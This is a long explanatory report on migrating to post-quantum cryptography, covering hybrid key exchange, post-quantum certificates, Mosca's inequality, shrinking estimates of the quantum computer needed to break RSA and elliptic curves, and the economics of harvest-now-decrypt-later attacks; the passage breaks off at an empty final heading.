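Governments disagree about how much to rely on hybrids. The US treats them as a temporary measure that each agency may choose. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) points out that Germany and France have their own hybrid requirements, which go beyond adopting the NIST standards. One reason for these requirements is that ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rest on structured lattices, so a single mathematical advance could weaken both key establishment and signatures.

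A hybrid helps when an attack breaks only one of its two algorithms. If somebody finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, as happened to SIKE, the elliptic-curve half still protects the connection. If the discoveries that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 turn out to weaken elliptic curves, ML-KEM would still protect hybrid connections. But a quantum computer that can break ML-KEM can presumably break the elliptic curve too, in which case the hybrid adds no protection.

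Anthropic's November result on lattices is a weak argument for combining ML-KEM with a classical method, because the attack needs a quantum computer. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the attack's running time at longer than the life of the galaxy. Anyone worried about better versions of the attack would need a second post-quantum method built on different mathematics. Bouke notes that some agencies' rules provide for this.

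For web traffic, the case for hybrids seems strong. The classical half makes up less than 3% of the data the browser sends for the key exchange, and the software for it already exists. The extra work is mainly writing and testing the code, then removing the classical half later. On a small device, or in a product that has to pass a slow certification, the added code and work could delay the whole migration. Requiring hybrids everywhere would then leave such systems on purely classical key establishment for longer, which is worse than using ML-KEM alone unless someone breaks ML-KEM first.

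### Replacing signatures and certificates

More organisations have to act before a website can change its signatures. In *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, Goldberg and Voci list clients, servers, certificate authorities, the public logs that record certificates, browsers, and the "root stores" that tell browsers which authorities to trust. A server gains little from a post-quantum certificate that browsers will reject, and browsers cannot require one until authorities issue them. Goldberg and Voci wrote in June 2026 that this part of the migration had only just begun. They think work on both parts has to start now, because the year between the two federal deadlines is too short to do one after the other.

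Size is the other difficulty. A typical secure web connection needs about five signatures and two public keys. The server signs the opening messages, authorities sign two certificates, and logs sign two receipts. At ML-DSA's smallest setting, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, which totals 14,724 bytes and matches the figure of about 15 kilobytes in Tom's Hardware. Sending that much data would noticeably slow down short visits.

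Google and Cloudflare plan to avoid most of this with Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority takes a large batch of certificates, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It signs only that final hash, which browsers can fetch in advance. A server then sends its certificate with the hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a batch of a million certificates, that takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The browser recomputes the final hash and checks that it matches the one it already holds. The connection still needs the server's own signature and public key, which brings the total to roughly 4.4 kilobytes.

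Chrome is due to support these certificates early in 2027, and IT-Administrator reports that most other large browsers have announced support. Cloudflare plans to issue its first ones for free around the same time as Chrome's launch, after a pilot with Chrome. Until then, ordinary websites have no practical way to offer a post-quantum certificate that browsers accept.

Companies that control both ends of a connection can migrate sooner. Cloudflare and its customers already have a relationship, so they can agree on their own certificates for the connection to the origin server. Valenta and Guthrie's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* describes how Cloudflare added ML-DSA to that connection in mid-2026. The cryptography was fairly easy, but the program that connects to origins used an encryption library that Cloudflare had not updated for four years. Updating it brought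 in four years of unrelated changes, including one that enforced a rule about how certificates declare their purpose.

Cloudflare's update rejected a small number of customers' certificates and caused an incident on 10 June 2026, even though engineers had tested it for weeks and released it slowly to catch such problems. Cloudflare then withdrew the update and repaired it. The company has specialists in this work and started early, so a hospital with older software and fewer staff should expect more trouble.

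A lack of validated hardware can stop the migration altogether. Certificate authorities and banks keep important signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that usually need official validation. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* reports that, as of early 2026, no manufacturer had completed one demanding level of US validation for a module with post-quantum algorithms inside the validated part. Buyers whose rules require that validation therefore had no post-quantum module they could install.

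Phones, cars and industrial controllers often have a hardware root of trust, a public key that the manufacturer wrote permanently into a chip. The device uses this key to check the first program that runs when it starts. If the key is for RSA or an elliptic curve, a software update can't change it, and an attacker with a quantum computer could eventually forge a signature that makes the chip accept malicious startup code. The owner has to replace the device or find another way to control who can reach it. Such devices therefore need post-quantum keys when they are manufactured, even though signatures elsewhere can wait until shortly before Q-day. A cautious choice of algorithm is also most valuable here. One NIST signature standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on the security of a hash function, and its long signatures matter less for a program that starts once a day.

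### Retiring the old methods

Adding post-quantum signatures does not protect anyone who still accepts the old ones. Suppose an origin server has both a classical and a post-quantum certificate so that older clients still work. An attacker with a quantum computer could sit between the client and the server, remove the post-quantum offer from their messages, and present a forged classical certificate. The client would mistake the attacker for an older server and continue. The only complete remedy for this downgrade attack is for the client to stop trusting classical certificates from that server. Organisations also have to replace passwords and other secrets that the old methods may have exposed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

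Removing an old method too early disconnects people who still rely on it. If a Cloudflare customer requires the hybrid but the origin server does not support it, every TLS 1.3 connection between Cloudflare and that server fails. Website owners therefore have a reason to keep the old method until almost all their visitors have moved. But once most have, owners may see little reason to spend more on the few who remain.

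A browser maker can make this decision for everyone. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027, 102 days later, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve. Visitors to an affected site will see a full-page warning.

Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that one monitoring site counted 629.3 million new certificates in November, of which 173.2 million, or 27.5%, came from issuers with P-256 keys. The share of websites may differ because one site can have many certificates. Google's own certificate authority had made RSA certificates its default by the time of the report and aimed to stop issuing the discouraged kind about a week later.

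This change is much faster than the retirement of SHA-1, which browsers stopped accepting 12 years after the first serious warning. But it is an easy case, because the replacement certificates are still classical. They use RSA or a larger elliptic curve, which existing software supports but a quantum computer would also break. Google mentions "emerging attacks" without describing any. The episode shows how quickly one company can make website owners act when a replacement is ready and cheap, but not how long a post-quantum replacement would take.

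### Making the next change easier

Some organisations will have to repeat parts of this work. NIST is still evaluating nine more signature schemes, and researchers may find a weakness in one of the standards already in use. China is developing its own post-quantum algorithms, so an international supplier may have to support more than one set. Cryptographic agility, the ability to swap algorithms without rebuilding the system, would make these changes easier.

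Bouke says agility depends on an accurate inventory, software that keeps applications separate from the algorithms they use, and someone with the authority to order a change everywhere. Cloudflare had these for its web connections. It introduced a draft version of the new hybrid in 2023 and later replaced it with the standard one. Its control software was less agile because the programming language's standard libraries did not yet support ML-DSA. Engineers patched one service themselves and then waited for the next version of the language, since patching every service would have been a "major chore".

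Agility creates a security risk, because a system that can use several algorithms gives an attacker more chances to steer it towards the weakest. Such a system therefore needs a way to switch algorithms off as well as on. Agility also isn't a good reason to wait for better algorithms. Cloudflare says in *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* that organisations should use ML-DSA for now, even though some of the nine candidates show promise.

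### Who can change a default, and who has to replace equipment

The migration is fastest where a central operator can change other people's systems. Browser makers update their software automatically, and Cloudflare can change its side of every connection. Payment networks may work similarly. The Quantum Insider reports that SWIFT, which carries messages between banks, is expected to make its network software post-quantum capable by 2027 and then give banks 15 months to move.

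Bitcoin has no such operator, so nobody can order owners to move their coins to a safer kind of address. This is a bigger obstacle than the technology for such addresses. A proposal from April 2026 would freeze the coins of owners who don't move, but the people who run and develop the network have not agreed to it.

Some industrial equipment has an owner who could order a change, but the hardware does not support it. Vincent Voci of Cloudflare told congressional staff at a November 2026 briefing, covered by MeriTalk, that equipment for monitoring the electric grid or running pipelines can stay in service for years, and that some of it cannot be upgraded. Operators can put newer equipment around it, for example to send its traffic through an encrypted tunnel. This protects the data in transit, but the old device still relies on the old signatures. Utilities and telecommunications companies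 often keep hardware for decades, so some of what they buy now will still be running after 2035.

Small firms depend on others for research and testing. Lindsay Fraser of the Blockchain Association told the same briefing that guidance from the Treasury and NIST could help companies that lack the resources to work through their options. A large cloud provider may handle much of the migration for small firms that run their software on its systems, but those firms still have to find out which parts are their own responsibility.

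Suppliers and customers can also wait for each other. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors will postpone the migration if customers do not ask for it. Gregory Carpenter, a partner at the consultancy CW-Pensec, said that even financial companies, which he considers the most advanced, do not yet require it of their vendors. The US government is trying to end this through its own purchasing. In January 2026 CISA published a list of product types in which post-quantum versions are widely available, including cloud platforms, browsers, web servers and messaging software. Agencies should now buy only post-quantum versions of these, and other categories will follow as products appear. The list starts with products that were already moving fastest, so it will probably do little at first for factories and power stations.

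The same division probably applies to fixes for software flaws that an AI model finds. A browser fix can reach most users within days, but a fix for a pipeline controller may have to wait for a maintenance shutdown or may be impossible to install. This is an inference from how updates reach machines, and neither Cloudflare nor GAO makes it in discussing the migration.

### Company targets and the cost of the rest

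In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for completing its migration, citing faster progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of what an attack would need. Google also builds quantum computers, so its deadline is some evidence of how soon informed people think Q-day could come. Cloudflare adopted the same deadline in April. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target to 2027, saying that AI-accelerated research had made the work more urgent. The new target covers certificates as well as encryption.

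A company's target mainly covers systems it controls. Cloudflare could meet its 2027 date while most of its customers' origin servers still lacked post-quantum key establishment, which only 18% supported in December 2026. Reports can also differ on what a target year refers to. Infosecurity Magazine lists Microsoft among the companies that plan a full migration by 2029, while The Quantum Insider gives 2029 as Microsoft's date for early adoption and 2033 as its date for completing the transition across its products.

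Carpenter accuses several large organisations of "quantum signalling", meaning that their announcements go further than their implementation. He gives no evidence against particular companies in the article. Anyone can check some claims by connecting to a public server and seeing whether it accepts the hybrid, but outsiders cannot check a company's internal logins, backups or signing keys this way. A statement that a product "supports" post-quantum cryptography may also mean only that a customer can turn it on.

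Migrating the US government's priority systems, or replacing those that cannot take the new methods, would cost about $7.1 billion, according to the published estimate. A significant portion would pay for replacing old systems, some of which agencies would presumably have had to replace anyway. The estimate is also rough, because it drew on the agencies' own assessments. GAO found that 21 of the 24 agencies admitted their assessments were not fully accurate, and the other three had made none.

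Testing was further behind. Twenty-three agencies had neither surveyed the products on the market nor tried any on their own systems, and the other had done only the survey. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) records 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 12 of those agencies agreed with them. Without tests, an agency cannot know how many of its systems need only an update and how many need replacing, which is probably the largest uncertainty in the cost.

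## Calculating when the migration must be finished

Whether a target of 2030 or 2035 is early enough depends on how long the data has to stay secret and when Q-day comes. The cryptographer Michele Mosca combined these two factors with the time a migration takes in an inequality, which can be derived by considering what happens to a single record.

### From one record to a deadline

Suppose a clinic sends a test result to a hospital over a connection with classical key establishment, and an attacker records the traffic. The clinic sends the result t years from today, where a negative t means it was sent in the past, and the result has to stay secret for x years, its secrecy lifetime. If Q-day comes z years from today, the attacker can read the result while it still has to be secret only if t + x is greater than z, which is the same as t being greater than z − x.

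The clinic finishes replacing its key establishment y years from now, and anything it sends after that is safe. The exposed records are therefore those it creates between z − x and y. If y comes before z − x, there are none. Otherwise some data is exposed, and the condition for that, y > z − x, is the same as Mosca's inequality:

x + y > z

Schwabe (2025) writes in *The migration to post-quantum cryptography* that "you should worry" if this inequality holds. The clinic has little control over x or z, so the inequality is most useful for setting the migration deadline, which is at least x years before Q-day.

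If the present is 2026, the secrecy lifetime is ten years and Q-day comes in 2032, then z is 6 and z − x is −4, so the exposure begins with records from 2022. The table compares two finishing dates, both for these records and for records that have to stay secret for only one year.

| Secrecy lifetime | Migration ends | Exposed records date from | Length of that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2035 | 2022 to 2035 | 13 years |
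| 10 years | 2030 | 2022 to 2030 | 8 years |
| 1 year | 2035 | 2031 to 2035 | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2030 | None | 0 |

For the ten-year records, finishing in 2030 instead of 2035 protects five years of future traffic, but not the traffic an attacker has already recorded. Even if the clinic finished today, its recorded traffic from 2022 to 2026 would be exposed. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to finish in 2022, two years before NIST published the first standards.

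The lengths in the table understate the benefit of finishing early, because later records are exposed for longer. A record from 2022 stops being sensitive just as Q-day arrives, while one from 2034 would be readable for all ten years that it is sensitive. We can measure total exposure by adding up the years each record is both readable and sensitive. If the clinic creates records at a steady rate, finishing in 2030 cuts this total by 60%, although the period in which exposed records are created shrinks by only 38%.

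The one-year records must be migrated by 2031, so finishing in 2030 leaves no exposure, while finishing in 2035 leaves four years of it.

### Why signatures follow a different rule

The secrecy lifetime doesn't matter for signatures, because a forger can do nothing before Q-day. The migration is late only if y is greater than z. If Q-day comes in 2032, the clinic can finish replacing its signatures in 2031 without loss, provided it has also stopped accepting the old ones. Goldberg and Voci infer from the 2031 US deadline for signatures that the government sees a non-negligible chance of a CRQC around then.

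Devices with a permanent verification key are an exception, because their service life replaces x. If an industrial controller lasts 20 years and Q-day comes in 2032, every controller installed since 2012 will still be running then. A controller installed in 2026 could accept forged startup code for its last 14 years.

The rule for signatures also applies to repairing software before attackers have an equivalent AI model. Recorded traffic does not help anyone exploit a flaw that the operator has since repaired, so a fix installed shortly before the end of the hardening window is worth as much as one installed at the start. Equipment that nobody can update is again the exception. This parallel is an inference from the two forms of the rule, and Goldberg and Voci do not draw it.

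### Why the estimated size of the machine fell

The value of z depends on how large a quantum computer the attack needs and how soon somebody can build one. Published estimates of the required size have fallen a lot since 2019, mostly because algorithms and error correction have improved.

Error correction accounts for most of the quantum computer's size. The physical qubits that engineers build go wrong about once in every thousand operations, but Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations in a row. Designers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them continually for errors. How long the attack takes depends largely on the number of Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit logic steps that take a lot of computing resources to do reliably.

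The figure of 20 million qubits and eight hours that Sarah D. cited comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). Craig Gidney of Google revised it in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). In March 2026, a group led by Google published an estimate for elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The same month, researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic proposed a quite different machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

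| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 11,961 | About 264 days | About 0.07% |
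| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | About 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | About 97 days | About 0.1% |

Google's two RSA estimates assume the same hardware, with qubits on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours and an error check every microsecond. The twentyfold reduction therefore comes entirely from changes in method. The 2019 algorithm needed more than 6,000 logical qubits because it did its arithmetic on numbers as long as the RSA key. Gidney works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, a method he adapted from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, and keeps only a 33-bit approximation of the final result. This reduces the total to about 1,400 logical qubits.

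Of those 1,400 logical qubits, 1,280 hold the input and are idle much of the time. Gidney stores them in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each, compared with 1,352 for an active one. The active qubits and a working area bring the total to 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. One run takes about 12 hours and the attack needs about nine runs on average, so this machine is many times slower than the larger one from 2019. However, an attacker decrypting traffic recorded years ago can easily wait a week.

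Elliptic-curve cryptography is easier to break than RSA because its keys are much shorter. Babbush and colleagues' attack needs 1,200 logical qubits, close to Gidney's number for RSA, but only 90 million Toffoli gates, compared with his 6.5 billion. A second version uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The machine can also do the first half of the calculation before the target key is revealed, which leaves 9 to 12 minutes of work afterwards. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might forge a competing payment before the original is recorded.

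The group withheld its circuits so that nobody could copy the attack, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it. The proof covers the step that requires the most computation, adding two points on the curve, and shows that a secret circuit of the stated size does this correctly for 9,000 random inputs. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent team openly published a construction in June that requires comparable computing resources. Withholding the circuits therefore delayed open publication of a comparable design by about three months at most.

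Gidney sees no way to cut his RSA figure by another factor of ten under the same hardware assumptions. Cain and colleagues reach a lower figure by assuming different hardware. Their qubits are single atoms held by laser beams, which can move any atom next to any other during the calculation. This permits error-correcting codes that store roughly one logical qubit for every three physical ones, though the full machine needs more qubits for processing. The machine would be slower, because they assume one error check per millisecond, a thousandth of the rate in Google's designs. The ten-day and 97-day figures also depend on running many operations in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call the qubit counts for those versions preliminary.

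Another proposal, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), estimates that 22,593 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so they need less error correction. The design also makes each qubit harder to build well, and the count is not directly comparable with Gidney's.

### What exists and what experts expect

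No existing machine comes close to any of these designs. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest devices had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits as of June 2026, and laboratories had demonstrated at most about a hundred logical qubits. The November overview in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* gives a range of hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Google's elliptic-curve design would need about 400 times as many physical qubits as the largest machines in the June count.

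The gap looks smaller for atoms. Cain and colleagues cite one experiment that ran error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms and another that trapped 6,100 atoms but didn't compute with them. Their 11,961-qubit design needs about twice as many atoms as the second experiment trapped. But nobody has combined the two results in one machine, and each check in the error-correction experiment took several milliseconds, not the one millisecond they assume.

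Qubit counts leave out much of the difficulty of building a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) puts the tolerable error rate for this task at less than one in ten trillion per logical operation. It also describes the large conventional computing system needed to control the qubits and process their measurements during the calculation. It estimates that reasonable designs will need a few hundred thousand to a few million physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues warn that some superconducting designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits rely on long-range connections that may be harder to manufacture than a larger, simpler chip. They consider a flat grid of half a million qubits better understood and probably more feasible.

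Sceptics can therefore fairly say that most of the recent change took place on paper. They also have an economic argument, which The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing's Asymmetric Risk Means One Break Is All It Takes* reported in May 2025. Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh said that ordinary computers improved so quickly because customers wanted more computing power, and that quantum computers have no such market yet. He guessed that going from about 100 qubits to the 10 million he thought necessary would take 15 to 22 years, but said he could be off by a decade either way.

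Boneh later co-authored Google's March 2026 paper, which puts the requirement at a twentieth of that number. If we keep his assumed growth rate and change only the requirement, the machine arrives four to six years sooner, between about 2036 and 2041. We calculated these dates from his old assumptions, and he has not forecast them himself. A theoretical improvement can bring Q-day closer without any change in hardware, because each halving of the requirement saves the time engineers would have needed to double the size of the machine.

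The newest expert survey gives similar dates. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of a CRQC at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. Each expert picks a range of likelihoods, and the published figures average the low ends and the high ends of those ranges separately. The high figure for ten years was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to the institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and 34% in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024). It then rose 15 points to 49% in the 2025 edition.

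That edition is dated 9 March 2026, before the Google and Oratomic papers, which helped persuade Cloudflare to adopt its 2029 target. The survey's estimates may also be for a later event than the one that matters for web traffic. In the 2023 edition, experts estimated when a machine would be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. A smaller machine that can break only elliptic curves, or one that takes a week, would be enough to read some recorded traffic.

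Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted curves to the survey's two pairs of figures. The chance of a CRQC reaches 50% after 10.2 years on the high figures and 14.8 years on the low ones, or in roughly 2036 and 2041. The same curves give a chance of between 12% and 28% that a CRQC will exist by 2032, the date in the clinic's example. Q-day by 2032 is therefore unlikely, but still too likely for a government to sensibly ignore.

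Even the later dates leave little time. If Q-day comes in 2041, records that must stay secret for ten years need protection from 2031, so an organisation that finishes migrating in 2035 leaves four years of records exposed. If it comes in 2036, the exposure begins with records created this year. Someone can therefore doubt that a large enough quantum computer will exist by 2030 and still accept the case for moving long-lived secrets by about then. Gidney does not expect such a computer by 2030, but he supports retiring the old methods from that year because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

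### What the inequality leaves out

Mosca's inequality assumes that the migration happens on a single day, but organisations move one system at a time. Suppose the clinic shifts its traffic evenly between 2026 and 2035. For the ten-year records, all traffic is exposed for the four years from 2022 to 2026, and on average half is exposed over the next nine. The total is equivalent to eight and a half years of traffic, almost the same as with a sudden switch in 2030. The clinic can reduce its risk further by moving its most sensitive systems first. Progress along the way can therefore matter as much as the official completion date.

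The inequality also leaves out the resources an attacker would need. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and also objects that the inequality treats exposure as all-or-nothing. An attacker could read an exposed record but might not think it worth the quantum computing time. Breaking one elliptic-curve key on the 11,961-qubit Oratomic design would occupy the whole machine for about nine months.

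The inequality also can't be used to prioritize the work. If Q-day is in 2032, every system that carries ten-year secrets over classical key establishment fails the test, whatever its owner does next. A hospital with 200 such systems would know that all of them are late, but not which to migrate first or whether to fix an ordinary security flaw before migrating any of them.

Shaw, an independent researcher, tries to supply a ranking by estimating how much money each further year of delay would cost. For ordinary theft, the yearly cost is the loss from a disclosure multiplied by its annual chance. For recorded traffic, it is

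V × τ × h × I

where V is the loss if the data gets out, τ is the new data per year as a share of what is at risk, and h is the share of the traffic an attacker can record. The last factor, I, is the probability that Q-day comes while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it. Shaw calculates it as the integral of f(t)e^(−κt) from now until the secrecy lifetime ends. Here f(t) is the probability density of Q-day, and κ is the annual rate of ordinary theft plus a discount rate for future losses.

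Suppose a disclosure of the clinic's archive would cost $10 million. A tenth of the data is new each year, an attacker can record half the traffic, and I is 60%. Each year of delay then adds $300,000 in expected losses. If the archive also has a 1% chance per year of ordinary theft, leaving that risk in place adds $100,000 a year. If migrating and fixing the theft risk would take equally long, the clinic should migrate first. Otherwise, Shaw divides each job's yearly cost of delay by the time the job takes and starts with the largest result.

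Shaw applied the method to four public software systems, using inputs he assumed based on their documentation. The largest change was in a national identity platform, where the packets sent by enrolment centres rose from sixth to first in the ranking. These packets must stay secret for decades, and few ordinary thieves target them. In a core-banking platform, where records last 5 to 15 years, adding the quantum risk did not change the order of the assets. When Shaw varied the inputs at random, the identity platform was the only system whose ranking changed more from the quantum risk than from plausible disagreement between analysts.

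For the most important asset in each system, the value of the data and the share that is new each year explained 73% to 91% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, while the date of Q-day explained only 3% to 17%. On Shaw's curves, Q-day almost certainly falls within the lifetime of data that must stay secret for 30 to 50 years, so the exact date hardly matters for that data. A better inventory may therefore help an organisation set priorities more than a better forecast of Q-day would, although these percentages depend on the ranges Shaw chose.

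Nobody has compared the method's results with actual losses. Shaw set every input himself, with help from a language model, and he calls the yearly share of new data the weakest of them. An earlier draft overstated the losses for two assets roughly tenfold. The formula still improves on a simple pass or fail, because an organisation using it has to write down the assumptions behind its order of work. But it covers only confidentiality, so signatures need a separate ranking.

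## Judging the threat from traffic recorded today

Mosca's inequality assumes that an attacker has recorded the traffic and will read it once a CRQC exists, but neither is certain. Several governments can probably copy traffic on a large scale, but there is little public evidence that anyone is storing it for a quantum computer, and reading it would be slow at first.

### From a tapped cable to a readable message

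The attacker first needs somewhere to copy traffic, such as a tap on a fibre-optic cable, a cooperative internet provider or a machine inside a data centre. They then decide which connections to store. Once they have a CRQC, they recover the keys of the connections they want and decrypt the contents.

Attackers who record encrypted traffic have to choose what to keep before they can read it. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the browser's opening message contains the website's name unencrypted, so an attacker can keep traffic to a hospital and ignore traffic to a video service. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but it only helps if the site shares its network address with many others, as sites behind Cloudflare do. Even then, an attacker can guess the site from the size and timing of the packets, though they will keep some useless sessions and miss some valuable ones.

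The recording must include all of the opening messages. Both machines mix a fingerprint of those messages into the session keys, so an attacker who is missing any part of them cannot rebuild the keys, even with a CRQC.

A stolen file is often less useful than a recorded connection to an attacker who later gets a CRQC. According to *Post-Quantum Security* (2024), stored data counts as quantum-safe if its owner encrypted it symmetrically. A CRQC doesn't help a thief who copies an AES-encrypted backup, or a set of encrypted AI model weights, unless the owner protected the AES key with RSA or an elliptic curve and the thief also copied the protected key.

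Blanco-Romero and colleagues rehearsed the final steps on two versions of TLS, the newer web protocol QUIC, and SSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the encryption software to save the secret that Shor's algorithm would recover. A separate program used that secret and the recorded packets to work out the correct session keys for every protocol, and a standard network tool could then decrypt the traffic.

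After the quantum computer's step in the attack, the remaining steps are routine. The test ran on one machine that lost no packets, so it doesn't show how complete recordings from a real cable tap would be.

### Why the attacker has to break sessions one at a time

In an older form of TLS, the browser chose a random secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term RSA public key. Anyone who later stole or computed the matching private key could read every recorded session that used it. Modern connections, like the one to the bank, have forward secrecy, which means losing a long-term key does not expose past sessions.

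A quantum attacker can still break these sessions, but usually has to run Shor's algorithm separately for each one because each has its own secret numbers.

| Type of connection | What one recovered key opens |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 with RSA key transport | Every recorded session that used the server's key |
| TLS 1.2 with fresh Diffie–Hellman secrets | One session |
| TLS 1.3 and QUIC | One session, including any later key updates |
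| TLS 1.3 "early data" | The first data sent in a chain of resumed sessions |
| SSH | The traffic up to the next key exchange |

With early data, a browser returning to a site encrypts its first request with a key from an earlier session. This saves a round trip, but breaking the earlier session also exposes the request.

### What it costs to keep the recordings

Blanco-Romero and colleagues also estimated the cost of storage. They multiplied a UN agency's estimate of broadband traffic in 2025, about 8.8 billion terabytes, by a commercial cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year. Compression would not reduce the cost, because encrypted data looks random. Storing 1% of the year's traffic for one year would cost about $1.1 billion, and storing all of it about $107 billion. Neither figure includes the cost of intercepting the traffic.

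The cost grows because the attacker has to keep each year's recordings until Q-day. If traffic and prices stayed constant, collecting 1% of traffic every year for ten years would cost about $59 billion. Blanco-Romero and colleagues allow for changes in both and estimate a total of roughly $10 billion to $100 billion. Magnetic tape would be much cheaper. At the price they use, $5.25 per terabyte, the tape for one year's 1% costs about $460 million and can last more than 50 years, although the attacker would still need tape drives, buildings and staff.

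Blanco-Romero and colleagues conclude that storage is "economically trivial" for an attacker who already has access to the traffic. This seems fair for a large state storing 1% of the world's traffic, but much less convincing for one storing all of it. Storing one year's traffic would cost almost exactly what the United States spent on intelligence in fiscal 2024, about $106 billion, and the bill would double the next year. As a sign of what states can build, they cite China's national storage target for 2025 of 1.8 billion terabytes, which would hold about 75 days of the world's traffic.

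Intercepting the traffic may be the larger obstacle. An agency that can tap cables at home, or order local providers to copy traffic, still has to get into networks elsewhere. Shaw also treats access to the channel as the limit on harvesting, though he says his estimates of how much an attacker can record are weak.

### How much anyone could read

Suppose a quantum computer needs one hour to recover each key, an assumption that Blanco-Romero and colleagues call aggressive. Running continuously, it would recover 8,760 keys a year. The designs in the previous section would recover anywhere from one key a year to nearly 30,000.

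| Machine | Time per elliptic-curve key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, 11,961 qubits | About 264 days | 1 |
| Cain and colleagues, about 26,000 qubits | About 10 days | About 36 |
| One-hour assumption | 1 hour | 8,760 |
| Babbush and colleagues, under 500,000 qubits | 18 to 23 minutes | About 23,000 to 29,000 |

People and their devices open about ten trillion internet sessions a day. An attacker who kept 1% of a year's sessions could decrypt about one in four billion of them by running the one-hour machine for a year.

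The attacker would therefore look for keys that decrypt a lot of traffic. An old server that still uses RSA key transport is an obvious target. On Gidney's design, recovering its key would take most of a week, but it might decrypt years of traffic. An email key can also decrypt years of messages, because many people keep the same key that long. A tunnel between two offices may carry thousands of people's work between key exchanges. Even a short session can be worth an hour of computing if it contains an administrator's password that still works.

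Most people's recorded sessions would probably stay unread for years after Q-day, because nobody would use a scarce quantum computer on them. A foreign ministry or a weapons manufacturer cannot count on this. Some recordings would also still be sensitive once quantum computers became faster and more numerous.

The migration helps attackers choose which traffic to store. A connection's opening messages show which key exchange it uses, so an attacker can discard the post-quantum sessions and store only the rest. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out this gain in efficiency but do not estimate it. Since 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum key establishment, an attacker with limited storage could now keep a much larger share of the traffic that remains vulnerable. An organisation that migrates late therefore can't assume that its traffic will go unrecorded because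 there is too much other traffic to store.

### What frequent rekeying adds

If two machines repeat the key exchange during a session, an attacker has to recover several keys to read all of it. SSH already allows this. In one test, Blanco-Romero and colleagues set SSH to change keys after every 64 kilobytes. Because the software counts padding and other overhead, it changed them after about 127 kilobytes of useful data. A five-megabyte transfer used 37 keys and added only about 2% to the recorded data. If an attacker needed one hour to recover each key, reading the whole transfer would take 37 hours.

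Rekeying does little to stop an attacker who wants only the start of a session. A password usually crosses the network in the first few kilobytes, before the first change of keys, so the attacker needs only one key to read it. Protecting it would mean changing keys every few kilobytes, and each exchange adds two to three kilobytes of traffic.

Most web traffic cannot use the method. TLS 1.3 has a "key update", but it derives each new key from the previous one without adding a fresh secret, so an attacker who recovers the first key can compute the rest. QUIC works the same way. Websites could open a new connection for every small piece of data, but this would be far too slow. Engineers have drafted two extensions that would add a fresh key exchange within a session, but neither was in use by March 2026.

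Hybrid key exchange is a better defense than rekeying where both machines support it. It adds a little over two kilobytes per connection and should stop the attack altogether, whereas the 37 keys in the SSH test added about 100 kilobytes and only multiplied the attacker's work by 37. Rekeying is most useful for connections that can't yet be upgraded, or as insurance in case somebody breaks ML-KEM. Padding messages to fill the attacker's storage is a worse idea, because the defender also has to pay to send every extra byte.

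### What the public record shows

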